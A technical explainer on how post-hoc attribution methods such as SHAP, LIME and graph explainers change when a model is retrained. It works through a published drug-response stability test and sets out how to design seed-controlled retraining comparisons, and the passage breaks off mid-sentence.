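# Stability of post-hoc explanations when a model is retrained

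## What stays fixed and what changes when a model is retrained

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction, produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. People use these methods in finance, medicine and law because the models are too complicated to read directly. The explanation is usually a short list of the inputs that mattered most to one prediction. Owners retrain their models when new data arrive, train them for longer, or rerun the same training script, and the explanations can change even where the predictions stay the same.

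*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who is refused by a lender's model. The explanation gives low salary as the main reason, so the applicant sets out to earn more. Then the lender updates the model. The applicant is still refused, but the main reason is now their credit score, and a higher salary is less likely to win the loan than the first explanation suggested. The applicant can't tell this from the decision, which is the same before and after. The paper's starting point is the "right to explanation", a regulatory principle under which people can ask for explanations they can act on when an algorithm decides against them, and an explanation that no longer holds after the next model update is not much use for that.

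### Predictors, attributions and training runs

The *predictor* is the trained model being explained, and a *post-hoc explainer* is a method for working out, after training, what a given prediction depended on. Many explainers return an *attribution*, which gives a score to each feature of the input, such as a column of a loan application, a word of a text, a pixel of an image or an edge of a graph. The *top-k list* is the k features with the highest scores, usually ranked by absolute value. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, four features get the scores −0.1, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so the top-2 list holds the second and fourth features.

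Lists like this matter because they are what people read. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical piece of information they rely on, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. The interviewees relied less on the raw scores, which 24 of them said are not directly comparable between explainers. One said they often check whether salary outranks credit score in loan approvals, the same ordering that flips in the lender's case.

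A neural network usually starts with random weights, which training adjusts gradually as it works through the data. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training, so a researcher can explain its prediction for the same input after 20 epochs and again after 60. The *seed* is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. "Retraining" can mean running more epochs, starting over with another seed, or training on new data, either from scratch or from the old weights (called fine-tuning).

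In a controlled comparison, the architecture, the task, the explainer and the instances being explained stay fixed. Accuracy usually stays about the same too, since a lender, for example, has little reason to deploy an update that predicts much worse. The weights change, and so do the model's outputs on inputs that nobody has checked.

### How four common explainers produce an attribution

Input gradients are the simplest of the four. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class with respect to every pixel. If the classifier were linear, these derivatives would be its weights; for a deep network, they are the weights of the best linear approximation near that image. A large derivative means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. A feature can matter a great deal overall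 but have a small derivative at that image, so the method can miss it.

SmoothGrad is a repair for another weakness. Gradients of deep networks fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest averaging the fluctuations away. They add random noise to the input $n$ times, compute the gradient map $M$ for each noisy copy, and take the mean:

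$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In their image experiments the maps looked much the same for any $n$ above 50.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) needs no gradients and can treat the predictor as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, copies with random words missing) and records the predictor's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and using at most K features. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

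SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the predictor's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in expected output. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. These averages are the scores, and they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. The popular version, Kernel SHAP, therefore estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression over a sample of subsets, and fills in the hidden features with values from a background sample of other people's data.

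An example with two features and invented figures, which we can work through by hand, reproduces the lender's problem. Suppose the predictor outputs a probability of refusal and the lender retrains it.

| Features revealed | Refusal probability, first predictor | Refusal probability, retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Credit score only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
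| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **SHAP score for income** | **0.35** | **0.175** |
| **SHAP score for credit score** | **0.25** | **0.425** |

With the first predictor, income adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after the credit score, for an average of 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.175 for the retrained predictor. Both predictors start from 0.30 and give the applicant a 0.90 probability of refusal, but the main reason has changed. The attributions contain no sampling error, and each is correct by SHAP's definition for the predictor it describes.

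The two predictors do give different answers for applicants who share this person's income but not the credit score, or the reverse. All four explainers depend only on how a predictor's output responds to its input, so, random sampling aside, retraining can change an attribution only if it changes the output for some input. Two predictors can agree on a test set and still get different attributions, because the test set covers only some thousands of actual cases and the explainers also draw on the predictor's behaviour around and between them.

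### Stability, robustness, faithfulness and agreement

Write $E(f, x)$ for the attribution that explainer $E$ gives for predictor $f$ at input $x$. *Stability* concerns a change of predictor: it is high if $E(f, x)$ and $E(f', x)$ are close, where $f'$ is the retrained version. *Robustness* concerns a change of input, with $f$ left alone. One common measure of it, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, list under the name max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution that any input within a small distance $r$ of $x$ can produce:

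$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|E(f, x') - E(f, x)\|$$

An explainer can be robust to changes in the input but unstable when the model is retrained. For example, a linear predictor's input gradient is the same at every input, so it is perfectly robust, but it still changes if retraining moves weight from income to credit score.

Agreement between explainers is also a separate matter, because the model and the input stay the same and only the explanation method differs, such as LIME versus SHAP. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered explainers that disagreed about the same prediction. This disagreement doesn't require retraining, so a lender could see it on the day the model first goes live.

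*Faithfulness* compares an explanation with the predictor itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They insist on separating it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but misdescribes the model. Stability compares explanations only with each other, so it does not measure whether they describe the predictor accurately.

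Papers use these terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions and found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, uses "continuity" instead of "robustness" or "stability" for small input changes. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) uses "explanatory robustness" for agreement between several explainers. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine text, images and other inputs, "stability" often means resistance to small input changes, but one study it covers applies the word to feature rankings across cross-validation folds. That is much closer to retraining, because each fold has its own training set. Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" sounds like stability but describes how attributions must respond when the model changes. If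 a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

Part of the problem is that explanations also have no settled definition. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting foundations before new methods, points out that even feature-based explanations lack a formal gold standard. The 34 respondents to its survey named 40 distinct methods in total, and about a quarter said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

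Meyer and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "robustness" when the model is fixed and "stability" when it is changing. The two words have the same meanings below.

### Where a changed explanation comes from

Suppose the lender explains the same refusal before and after an update, and the top-3 list is different. A changed predictor could be the cause, as in the table above, but the list might have changed even without an update.

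*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a neural network that predicts credit risk. The model refuses, with high confidence, a loan to an applicant called Alice, and SHAP lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second SHAP run on the same trained model and the same application gives three different features: savings status, checking account status and credit history. This change is *explainer noise*, which comes from the explainer's own random sampling or optimisation while the predictor stays fixed.

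How much of it there is depends on the explainer. A plain input gradient involves no sampling, so for a fixed predictor and input it comes out the same every time. SmoothGrad draws random noise, Kernel SHAP draws background rows and subsets of features, and LIME draws altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to this sampling because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, and treats the sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Anyone who compares two training runs with one of the sampling explainers, and runs it once on each, will mix noise into the result. Hwang and colleagues deal with this by using two seeds, one for training the model and one for the explainer's background sample, and varying one at a time. (Even this is not airtight, since some of the random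 choices inside Kernel SHAP escape the second seed.)

New training data can change an explanation by changing the predictor, which is the case Meyer and colleagues study. In one of their experiments, they train the original model on World Health Organization life-expectancy data up to 2011 and retrain it on the full data set, which includes later years. New data can also affect the explanation directly. SHAP, for example, fills in hidden features from a background sample, and Hwang and colleagues stress that a different background distribution changes the quantity being estimated. If a lender updates the background sample along with the training set, SHAP scores could change even if the new predictor were identical to the old one.

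By holding the data fixed and measuring the noise, a researcher can isolate the effect of the changed predictor. It is harder to determine what a large or small overlap between the top-k lists before and after retraining implies about the explainer.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption they state without endorsing. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions, and low overlap after retraining would be direct evidence of unfaithfulness. But retrained models rarely make the same predictions everywhere, and a task can have many about equally accurate models that work differently inside (a *Rashomon set*). If the lender's new model really does rely on credit score, an explainer that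 still ranked income first would be wrong.

A high overlap is also ambiguous. It might come from a faithful explainer applied to a predictor that hardly changed, but an explainer that ignored the predictor and returned "income" for every applicant would get a perfect score.

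## A published test: a drug-response model after 4,000 and 5,000 epochs

Cancer researchers test drugs on cell lines, populations of tumour cells that laboratories keep growing. A model that predicts which drugs work on which cell lines could make many of these tests unnecessary, and its developers hope it will one day help doctors choose treatments. A doctor would want to know what such a prediction is based on. Li, Gui and colleagues (2024) introduced an explainer for this purpose, CETExplainer, in *Controllable Edge-Type-Specific Interpretation in Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks*. In one test, they explained the same predictions after 4,000 and 5,000 epochs of training the predictor, and counted how many items the two explanations had in common. They ran the same test on two older explainers, GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE.

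In *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, Halliwell (2022) had left open the very similar question of how explanations would change if the predictor became slightly more or less accurate. Halliwell's thesis project compared ExplaiNE and GNNExplainer on graphs of family relationships, but kept what the predictor had learned fixed. Halliwell also wanted to know whether a bad explanation comes from a flawed explainer or from a predictor that has learned a poor representation of the data.

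### The predictor and its graph

Li and colleagues' data set holds 17,071 responses of 477 cell lines to 157 drugs, each labelled sensitive or resistant. In *DRExplainer*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, use a data set of the same size and describe how they built it. They label each response by its IC50, the concentration at which a drug has half its maximum inhibiting effect, so a lower value means that less of the drug is needed. They count a response as sensitive if the natural logarithm of the IC50 is below −3 and as resistant if it is above 3, and they leave out everything in between. This gives 1,000 sensitive responses and 16,071 resistant ones.

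They then turn the data into a graph whose nodes are the cell lines and drugs. It has four types of edge: a cell line is sensitive to a drug, a cell line is resistant to a drug, two cell lines are similar, or two drugs are similar. The predictor estimates whether a missing edge between a cell line and a drug should be there and, if so, which type it should be.

Both papers use a relational graph network for this. Each node starts with an embedding, a vector of numbers that encodes the cell line's genetic data or the drug's molecular structure. Each layer of the network then updates the embedding with information from the node's neighbours. In Shi and colleagues' version, the update for node $i$ is

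$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_i + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} W_r h_j\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is the node's embedding before the update, $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours that an edge of type $r$ connects to $i$, $c_{i,r}$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The matrices $W$ are what training adjusts. There is a separate one for each edge type, so the network can treat "resistant to this drug" differently from "similar to this cell line". After two such layers, a node's embedding carries information from its neighbours and from their neighbours. To score a possible edge, the predictor multiplies the two nodes' embeddings together number by number, weights each product according to the edge type, and adds up the results.

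An explanation of a predicted edge is a short list of existing edges. For example, Shi and colleagues' model predicts that the cell line SKOV3 is sensitive to the drug 5-fluorouracil. To explain this, their explainer lists four edges recording that other cell lines are sensitive to the same drug, and one recording that SKOV3 is similar to another cell line, GCT. Going by the paper's edge counts, an average cell line and an average drug together have a few hundred edges that could be listed.

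### How the three explainers choose edges

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that is enough, by itself, to keep the prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, express this as maximising the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and a subgraph $G_S$ (along with the features $X_S$ of its nodes):

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

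$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the predictor is fixed, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the predictor least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is out of the question, since their number grows exponentially with the size of the graph. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, which works like a dimmer switch, and adjusts all these numbers together by gradient descent:

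$$\min_{M}\; -\log P_{\Phi}\left(Y = y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\; X\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained predictor, $y$ is the prediction to be explained, $A$ is the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes share an edge), and $\sigma(M)$ is the mask of dimmer settings that multiplies $A$ entry by entry. Leaving every edge at full strength would usually preserve the prediction, so Ying and colleagues add a penalty on the total size of the mask. They add a second penalty that pushes each setting towards fully on or fully off. Finally, they remove edges whose settings fall below a threshold. On real-world data they set the size of an explanation at 10.

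The predictor stays fixed while the mask is trained, but each prediction needs a newly trained mask, so an explainer like this has epochs of its own. Ying and colleagues trained their predictors for 1,000 epochs and each mask for 100 to 300. They also point out that the objective is not convex, so the search may settle in a local minimum. A second search from another starting point could settle in a different one, which is a source of explainer noise.

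CETExplainer also uses the mutual information between a subgraph and the prediction, and adds preset weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 for the four edge types. Two types get four times the weight of the other two, whatever the predictor has learned. Li and colleagues added the weights because, they say, general-purpose graph explainers often overlook what is biologically significant. The review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* makes the same criticism of GNNExplainer, whose objective does not account for biological plausibility, so the method can pick edges that are statistically important but make little sense as a mechanism.

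ExplaiNE scores each edge by how much the probability of the predicted link would change if that edge were slightly weaker. Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019), in *ExplaiNE*, illustrate this with a network of friendships among the 34 members of a karate club. A model gives a high probability to a link between members 33 and 24. Some of member 33's friendships pull the member's embedding towards member 24. These friendships explain the prediction, because weakening them would make the link less likely. Friendships that pull the embedding away from member 24 get negative scores.

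The obvious way to answer the question would be to delete a link, retrain, and look at the new probability. Kang and colleagues reject this because it would take far too long, and also because retraining is erratic. Removing a single link can change which embedding is optimal so thoroughly that the new probability is hard to interpret, even if training starts from the old embedding. They calculate the effect of an infinitesimal change instead:

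$$\frac{\partial g_{ij}}{\partial a_{kl}} = -\,\nabla_X g_{ij}(X^*)^{T}\; H^{-1}\; \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}$$

In this formula, $g_{ij}$ is the probability of the predicted link, $a_{kl}$ is the strength of an existing link, and $X^*$ is the trained embedding. $F$ is the gradient of the training objective with respect to the embedding, and $H$ (no longer entropy) is the matrix of that objective's second derivatives. The last factor is how much a change in the existing link's strength changes the gradient. $H^{-1}$ converts this into a change in the embedding, and the first factor converts that into a change in the predicted link's probability. The derivation requires training to have reached an optimum, where $F$ is zero. A practical version considers only links attached to one of the predicted link's two nodes and ignores indirect effects on the other node.

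Shi and colleagues adapted ExplaiNE to drug response by taking the gradient of the predictor's score with respect to the adjacency matrix, for edges attached directly to the cell line or the drug. Like plain input gradients, the resulting edge scores contain no explainer noise, but they depend on the exact slope of the predictor's output at one point. Ying and colleagues had warned against gradients for graph networks for a related reason. An edge is either present or absent, and a gradient with respect to it can be very large but only over a very small interval.

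### Counting the shared edges

Li and colleagues measure stability by comparing each prediction's list of edges at the two training lengths. Let $E$ be the set of predicted edges that they explain, and let $T_{4000}(e)$ and $T_{5000}(e)$ be the top-k lists for edge $e$ from the two predictors. The score is

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \left|\,T_{4000}(e) \cap T_{5000}(e)\,\right|$$

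which is the number of edges that the two lists share, averaged over the explained predictions. Here is an invented example with three explained edges and lists of length three, where each letter stands for an edge of the graph.

| Explained edge | List at 4,000 epochs | List at 5,000 epochs | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell line 1 – drug P | a, b, c | b, a, d | 2 |
| Cell line 2 – drug P | e, f, g | g, f, e | 3 |
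| Cell line 3 – drug Q | h, i, j | m, n, o | 0 |

The stability is (2 + 3 + 0) / 3, or about 1.67. Order within a list doesn't affect the score, so cell line 2 gets the maximum score of 3 even though its top and bottom edges swapped places. The average describes none of the three cases well, since one explanation kept all three edges and another kept none.

The score is a count, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the lists. An average of 1.67 is more than half of the maximum if the lists have three edges, but only about a sixth if they have ten. Li and colleagues don't give the list length, k, with their stability results, but they refer elsewhere to the "top 10 explanations for each edge", so k is very probably 10 here too.

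### Eight edges in ten, or one

On the second fold (one of several splits of the data into training and test sets), CETExplainer and GNNExplainer both averaged above 8.0, while ExplaiNE averaged 1.058. If each list has ten edges, the two mask-based explainers kept more than eight on average when the predictor went from 4,000 to 5,000 epochs, and ExplaiNE kept about one.

The paper's counts of explained edges add up to 3,296. If all of them entered the average, ExplaiNE's lists had 32,960 places in total, and about 3,500 of these held the same edge at both training lengths. For each of the other two explainers, more than 26,000 places did. As in the invented example, very different patterns could produce the same average. A score of 1.058 might mean that nearly every list kept a single edge, or that one list in ten kept all ten edges and the rest kept none. This difference matters to the model's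 users because in the second case some explanations would be safe to rely on after an update.

Li and colleagues conclude that ExplaiNE is more sensitive to how the predictor was trained, and they count stability among CETExplainer's advantages. But GNNExplainer also scored above 8.0, so the preset weights are not necessary for a high score on this test, although they may still contribute to CETExplainer's score.

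Li and colleagues report another result about epochs. They also compared explanations with reference explanations built from biological data, at various points from 10 to 90 epochs. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed edges that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference edges that are in the list), and F1 peaked at 70 epochs. These are almost certainly epochs of training the explainer's mask, because they write of "the optimal epoch for CETExplainer" and the numbers are of the same order as Ying and colleagues' 100 to 300. The result therefore doesn't show that the predictor gives its best explanations after 70 epochs or that 4,000 is far too many.

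### What the design leaves open

All three explainers were tested on the same change in training length, so the comparison between them is fairly informative. A different fold or seed also seems unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as the one between 8 and 1. But Li and colleagues report one fold and no repeated seeds, so the results don't show how much each score would vary. We therefore can't tell whether CETExplainer is more stable than GNNExplainer.

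The test also can't establish a trend, because it compares only two training lengths. ExplaiNE's lists might keep changing at the same rate however long training continues, or they might settle down after 6,000 epochs. They might also have been changing faster at 1,000. The comparison covers one stretch late in training, from 4,000 to 5,000 epochs, which is a 25% increase.

Li and colleagues don't say whether the two predictors are checkpoints from one run or come from separate runs. If they are checkpoints, the scores would measure how much the explanations changed over 1,000 extra epochs. If they come from separate runs with different seeds, ExplaiNE's low score might have little to do with the length of training.

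The test also did not measure explainer noise, which would require running each explainer a second time on an unchanged predictor. Noise is unlikely to explain ExplaiNE's result, because ExplaiNE has no random search. For the mask-based explainers, noise would normally lower the overlap, so their high scores seem more reliable, unless each mask started from the same random numbers at 4,000 and 5,000 epochs. In that case, a search that moved only a little from its starting point would return similar lists for almost any predictor.

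There is also no chance baseline, meaning the overlap that random lists would have, which depends on how many candidate edges each prediction has.

The biggest gap is that Li and colleagues did not measure how much the predictor itself changed. Shi and colleagues' similar predictor did best at 5,000 epochs, but its overall accuracy varied only marginally with the number of epochs. If the same is true here, the two predictors are about equally accurate overall, but their outputs for individual edges may still differ. Li and colleagues could have compared the two predictors' scores for each explained edge, or counted the predictions that flipped. Without such a measurement, ExplaiNE's 1.058 could mean either that it is oversensitive to a tiny change or that it detects a substantial change that the other two explainers miss.

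A list of edges can also change a great deal without getting worse. In one case study, Shi and colleagues examine a prediction that the cell line SW48 is resistant to the drug QS11, and list the five edges chosen by ExplaiNE and the five chosen by their own mask-based explainer. All ten edges are in the reference explanations, and the two lists have none in common. This compares two explainers rather than two predictors, but it shows that one prediction can have at least ten acceptable edges. Over the whole benchmark, ExplaiNE had slightly lower precision than the mask-based explainer (0.398 against 0.420), and the gap in recall was larger (0.293 against 0.374).

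## Setting up a retraining comparison

To repeat Li and colleagues' test without its gaps, a researcher has to make several choices before counting shared edges. The first is which predictors to use, because that determines how a changed explanation can be interpreted.

### Which predictors to compare

| Comparison | What the two predictors have in common | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Starting weights, data, and all training up to the earlier checkpoint | Do explanations change if this run continues? |
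| Separate runs of different length | Architecture and data | Does longer training lead to different explanations? |
| Equally long runs with different seeds | Architecture, data and training length | How much do explanations depend on chance? |
| Fine-tuning | The old weights, as a starting point | What will users see after an incremental update? |
| Retraining from scratch on changed data | Architecture, some of the data, and sometimes the starting weights | What will users see after a full rebuild? |

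Checkpoints take the least compute, since one run supplies all of them, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers and counted how often two networks gave the same picture different labels. Checkpoints from one run mostly agreed, while networks with different starting weights disagreed much more, despite reaching similar accuracy. So if a lender's explanations barely change between epochs 60 and 80, that is only weak evidence that they would stay stable in a rerun from scratch.

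*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite, because its networks followed very similar paths in "prediction space" whatever their starting weights. The two results may be compatible. The paths run from uninformed predictions to the correct answers, and two networks that are close together on that scale can still make different predictions for particular test images.

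Separate runs of different length are harder to interpret. If their seeds differ too, a changed explanation could come from the extra training or from chance, so the researcher needs pairs of runs of equal length as a baseline. If the explanations from a 4,000-epoch run and a 5,000-epoch run overlap as much as those from two 4,000-epoch runs, the extra 1,000 epochs had no visible effect.

If two runs of different lengths use the same seeds, the longer run should pass through the shorter run's final weights, so comparing them amounts to comparing two checkpoints from one run. This doesn't hold if the learning rate (the size of the training steps) follows a schedule tied to the planned length. For example, Fort and colleagues' 160-epoch runs on ImageNet, a large image collection, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 80 and 120. A checkpoint from epoch 80 has had no training at the lower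 rates, whereas a run planned for 80 epochs would normally finish at lower rates.

Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee that two runs share a history. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even extremely small perturbations early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. If two runs are supposed to be identical up to epoch 40, it is worth checking that their weights match at that point.

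A retraining comparison can also use several seeds. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) use one for the starting weights, one for the order of the data and one for dropout, which switches off random units during training. They vary each seed alone and then all three together, training 100 models each time. This shows which kind of randomness changes the explanations, rather than only the combined effect, as a single seed for everything would.

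Some predictors do not change when they are retrained with a new seed. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, explains classifiers that tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. Many of them are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, which have a single optimum for given data and a given penalty. Rerunning one with a new seed would give the same model and a perfect but meaningless stability score. Boosted trees vary with the seed only if training uses a random sample of rows or columns, so Bensmail turns that sampling on and checks that different seeds produce different models.

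A comparison that tests the effect of new data usually changes only the data. Meyer and colleagues therefore reuse the original starting weights when they retrain from scratch. A lender that changes both the data and the seed can still learn what explanations its customers will see, but it can't tell how much of the change in them the new data caused.

### The probe set

Every predictor should be explained on the same applicants, the probe set. Otherwise, a lower overlap between explanations might only mean that the later applicants were harder to explain. The probe set should also stay out of every training set, including later ones, because a predictor may behave differently on applicants it was trained on.

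Within each data split, Bensmail explains every model's predictions for the same 200 held-out patients. These patients are all close calls: a separate reference model gave each a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. This allows a fair comparison between models, but the results may not carry over to patients whose predictions are clear-cut.

In another experiment, Bensmail resampled the training data, so each model had its own held-out patients. Each gene list is an average over patients, so two lists could differ because of the models or because of the patients. To separate these causes, Bensmail compared one model on two separate groups of patients, two models on the same group, and two models on separate groups. All the groups were the same size, because averages over fewer patients are noisier. The two models' lists still differed when computed on the same patients, so the patients were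 not the main cause.

Apicella and colleagues compare two models' attributions only on inputs that both models assign to the same class. This matches the lender's problem, where the decision stays the same but the reason changes. It also avoids comparing an explanation of "cat" with an explanation of "dog", although explaining the same class for both models would avoid this without discarding any inputs.

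When there are many models, filtering each pair separately means that different pairs are compared on different instances. Keeping only the instances on which all the models agree gives one common set, but it may be small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Apicella and colleagues found that up to about half of the test images received conflicting labels from models of similar accuracy. The remaining images are probably the easy ones, and filtering may make explanations look more stable than they are. It's safer to report the overlap both for the whole probe set and for the instances on which the models agree, along with the share of instances that the filter keeps.

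### Accuracy and prediction agreement

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a predictor has changed. Two predictors that are both 90% accurate might make exactly the same mistakes, or they might make mistakes on entirely different instances and disagree about 20% of them. Fort and colleagues measure this directly as the fraction of $N$ test instances that get different labels:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_n) \neq f'(x_n)\right]$$

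They then divide $d$ by the error rate, because less accurate predictors can disagree more. In the example, the result lies between 0 and 2.

The researcher should save the predicted probabilities for the probe set as well as the labels, because a refusal probability can move from 0.55 to 0.95 without changing the decision. It also helps to decide in advance how much two predictors may differ in accuracy and still count as equally good. Bensmail allows one percentage point. Without a fixed limit, it would be easy to drop an inconvenient run after seeing its explanations.

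With these records, the researcher can plot each instance's overlap against the change in its probability. If overlap is low mostly where the probability moved a lot, the explanations probably changed because the predictor did. Low overlap where the probability hardly moved is more interesting but still ambiguous, since the predictor may have changed for nearby inputs.

A researcher can check this with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which query the predictor on altered copies of the input. If the explainer uses the same copies for both predictors, the researcher can also save and compare the predictors' outputs. Nearly identical outputs with very different top-k lists would suggest that the features were almost tied, or that the explainer exaggerates small changes. This comparison would have helped interpret ExplaiNE's score of 1.058, although ExplaiNE makes no such queries, so the researcher would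 have to choose the altered graphs.

### Two seeds, and why to cross them

Hwang and colleagues write an explanation as $\phi(x; s_m, s_e)$, where the model seed $s_m$ controls training and the explainer seed $s_e$ controls which background rows SHAP draws. Their dual-seed protocol has two parts:

1. Train the model with several values of $s_m$ and explain each version with the same explainer setting. Differences between these explanations count as model-induced.
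2. Keep one trained model and explain it with several values of $s_e$. Differences here count as explainer-induced.

Each part of the comparison uses five runs. An earlier paper, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), used much the same scheme on models of student performance. It varied the training seed, then chose one model and ran the explainer five times on the same 100 students per course.

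The protocol requires few runs and shows roughly whether the model or the explainer deserves attention, but it leaves most combinations of their seeds untested. Five model seeds and five explainer seeds give 25 combinations. The protocol varies each seed while holding the other fixed, which covers nine combinations if the two sets of runs share one. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their design is "not a full factorial experiment".

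A *crossed* design runs every explainer seed on every trained model. It shows whether explanations are noisier for some models than for others, which testing many seeds on a single model can't. It also avoids relying on a single explainer seed to compare models. Fixing the seed holds the explainer's noise constant but doesn't remove it, so every comparison depends on one draw of background data, and another draw might give a different answer.

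The crossed design also allows a like-for-like comparison. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that top-10 lists share 8 features on average when only the explainer seeds differ, and 5 when the models differ too. Explainer noise alone reduces the overlap from 10 to 8, and changing the model reduces it further to 5. Lists from different models with the *same* explainer seed might share 6, because they use the same background rows. Comparing that 6 with the 8 would understate the effect of the model.

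Researchers can also use a crossed design to estimate how much each source contributes to the total variance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) does this with five sources for automated interpretability, in which language models describe the parts of other models. Each source's share depends on the measure as well as on the models. For the small language model Pythia-160M, one source accounted for 50% of the variance in one score (95% interval 46% to 54%) but only 11% in another.

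This comparison works only if the seeds control all the randomness. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed setting for choosing subsets of features had no effect when it could not use every subset. Their limit was 1,024 subsets, enough to cover every subset of ten features, so three of their four data sets avoid this problem. The fourth, German Credit, has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, so some of the differences they count as model-induced there may be explainer noise. They also tested a variant, Permutation SHAP, but don't claim to control its internal randomness. A simple check is to run the explainer twice with every seed fixed. If the scores differ, some randomness is still uncontrolled.

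For an explainer without sampling, one run per predictor is enough. Bensmail's results suggest how much sampling noise can matter. Two strongly penalised models shared 93% of their top 50 genes under SHAP, which is deterministic for logistic regression, and 78% under LIME, which samples. Noise may not account for the whole gap, because the two methods also explain different outputs (log-odds for SHAP and probabilities for LIME).

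### How many runs

Five runs give $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$ pairs, but they are not independent measurements. Each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects 40% of the pairs.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) includes a table comparing sparse autoencoders retrained with five seeds. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. The average similarity between matched features is 0.886 over the ten pairs of runs. Seed 1 is slightly unusual and affects four of those pairs, which average 0.854, while the other six average 0.907.

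The cost of this dependence is easy to calculate. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one pair's overlap and $\rho$ the correlation between two pairs that share a run. With five runs, each pair shares a run with six others, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean overlap}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{10}\,(1 + 6\rho)$$

If the runs are independent, $\rho$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The ten pairs are equivalent to ten independent pairs when $\rho = 0$, but to only 2.5 when $\rho = 0.5$.

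Testing more instances doesn't make up for too few training runs. One of Hwang and colleagues' test sets has 9,000 loan records, which gives 90,000 comparisons for each model type and source of variation, but all of them come from the same five runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about methods that trace predictions back to training examples. Every query shares the training run, so that run's random errors are correlated across queries.

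An interval for the average overlap should therefore reflect the limited number of both runs and instances. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in the language model BERT, with 25 training runs of each and 60 occupations as test cases. The difference was significant when they resampled only the runs (p = 0.005), but not when they resampled only the occupations (p = 0.053) or both (p = 0.132).

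Their method is for scores that belong to one model, such as accuracy. Overlap belongs to a pair of models, so the procedure needs a small change:

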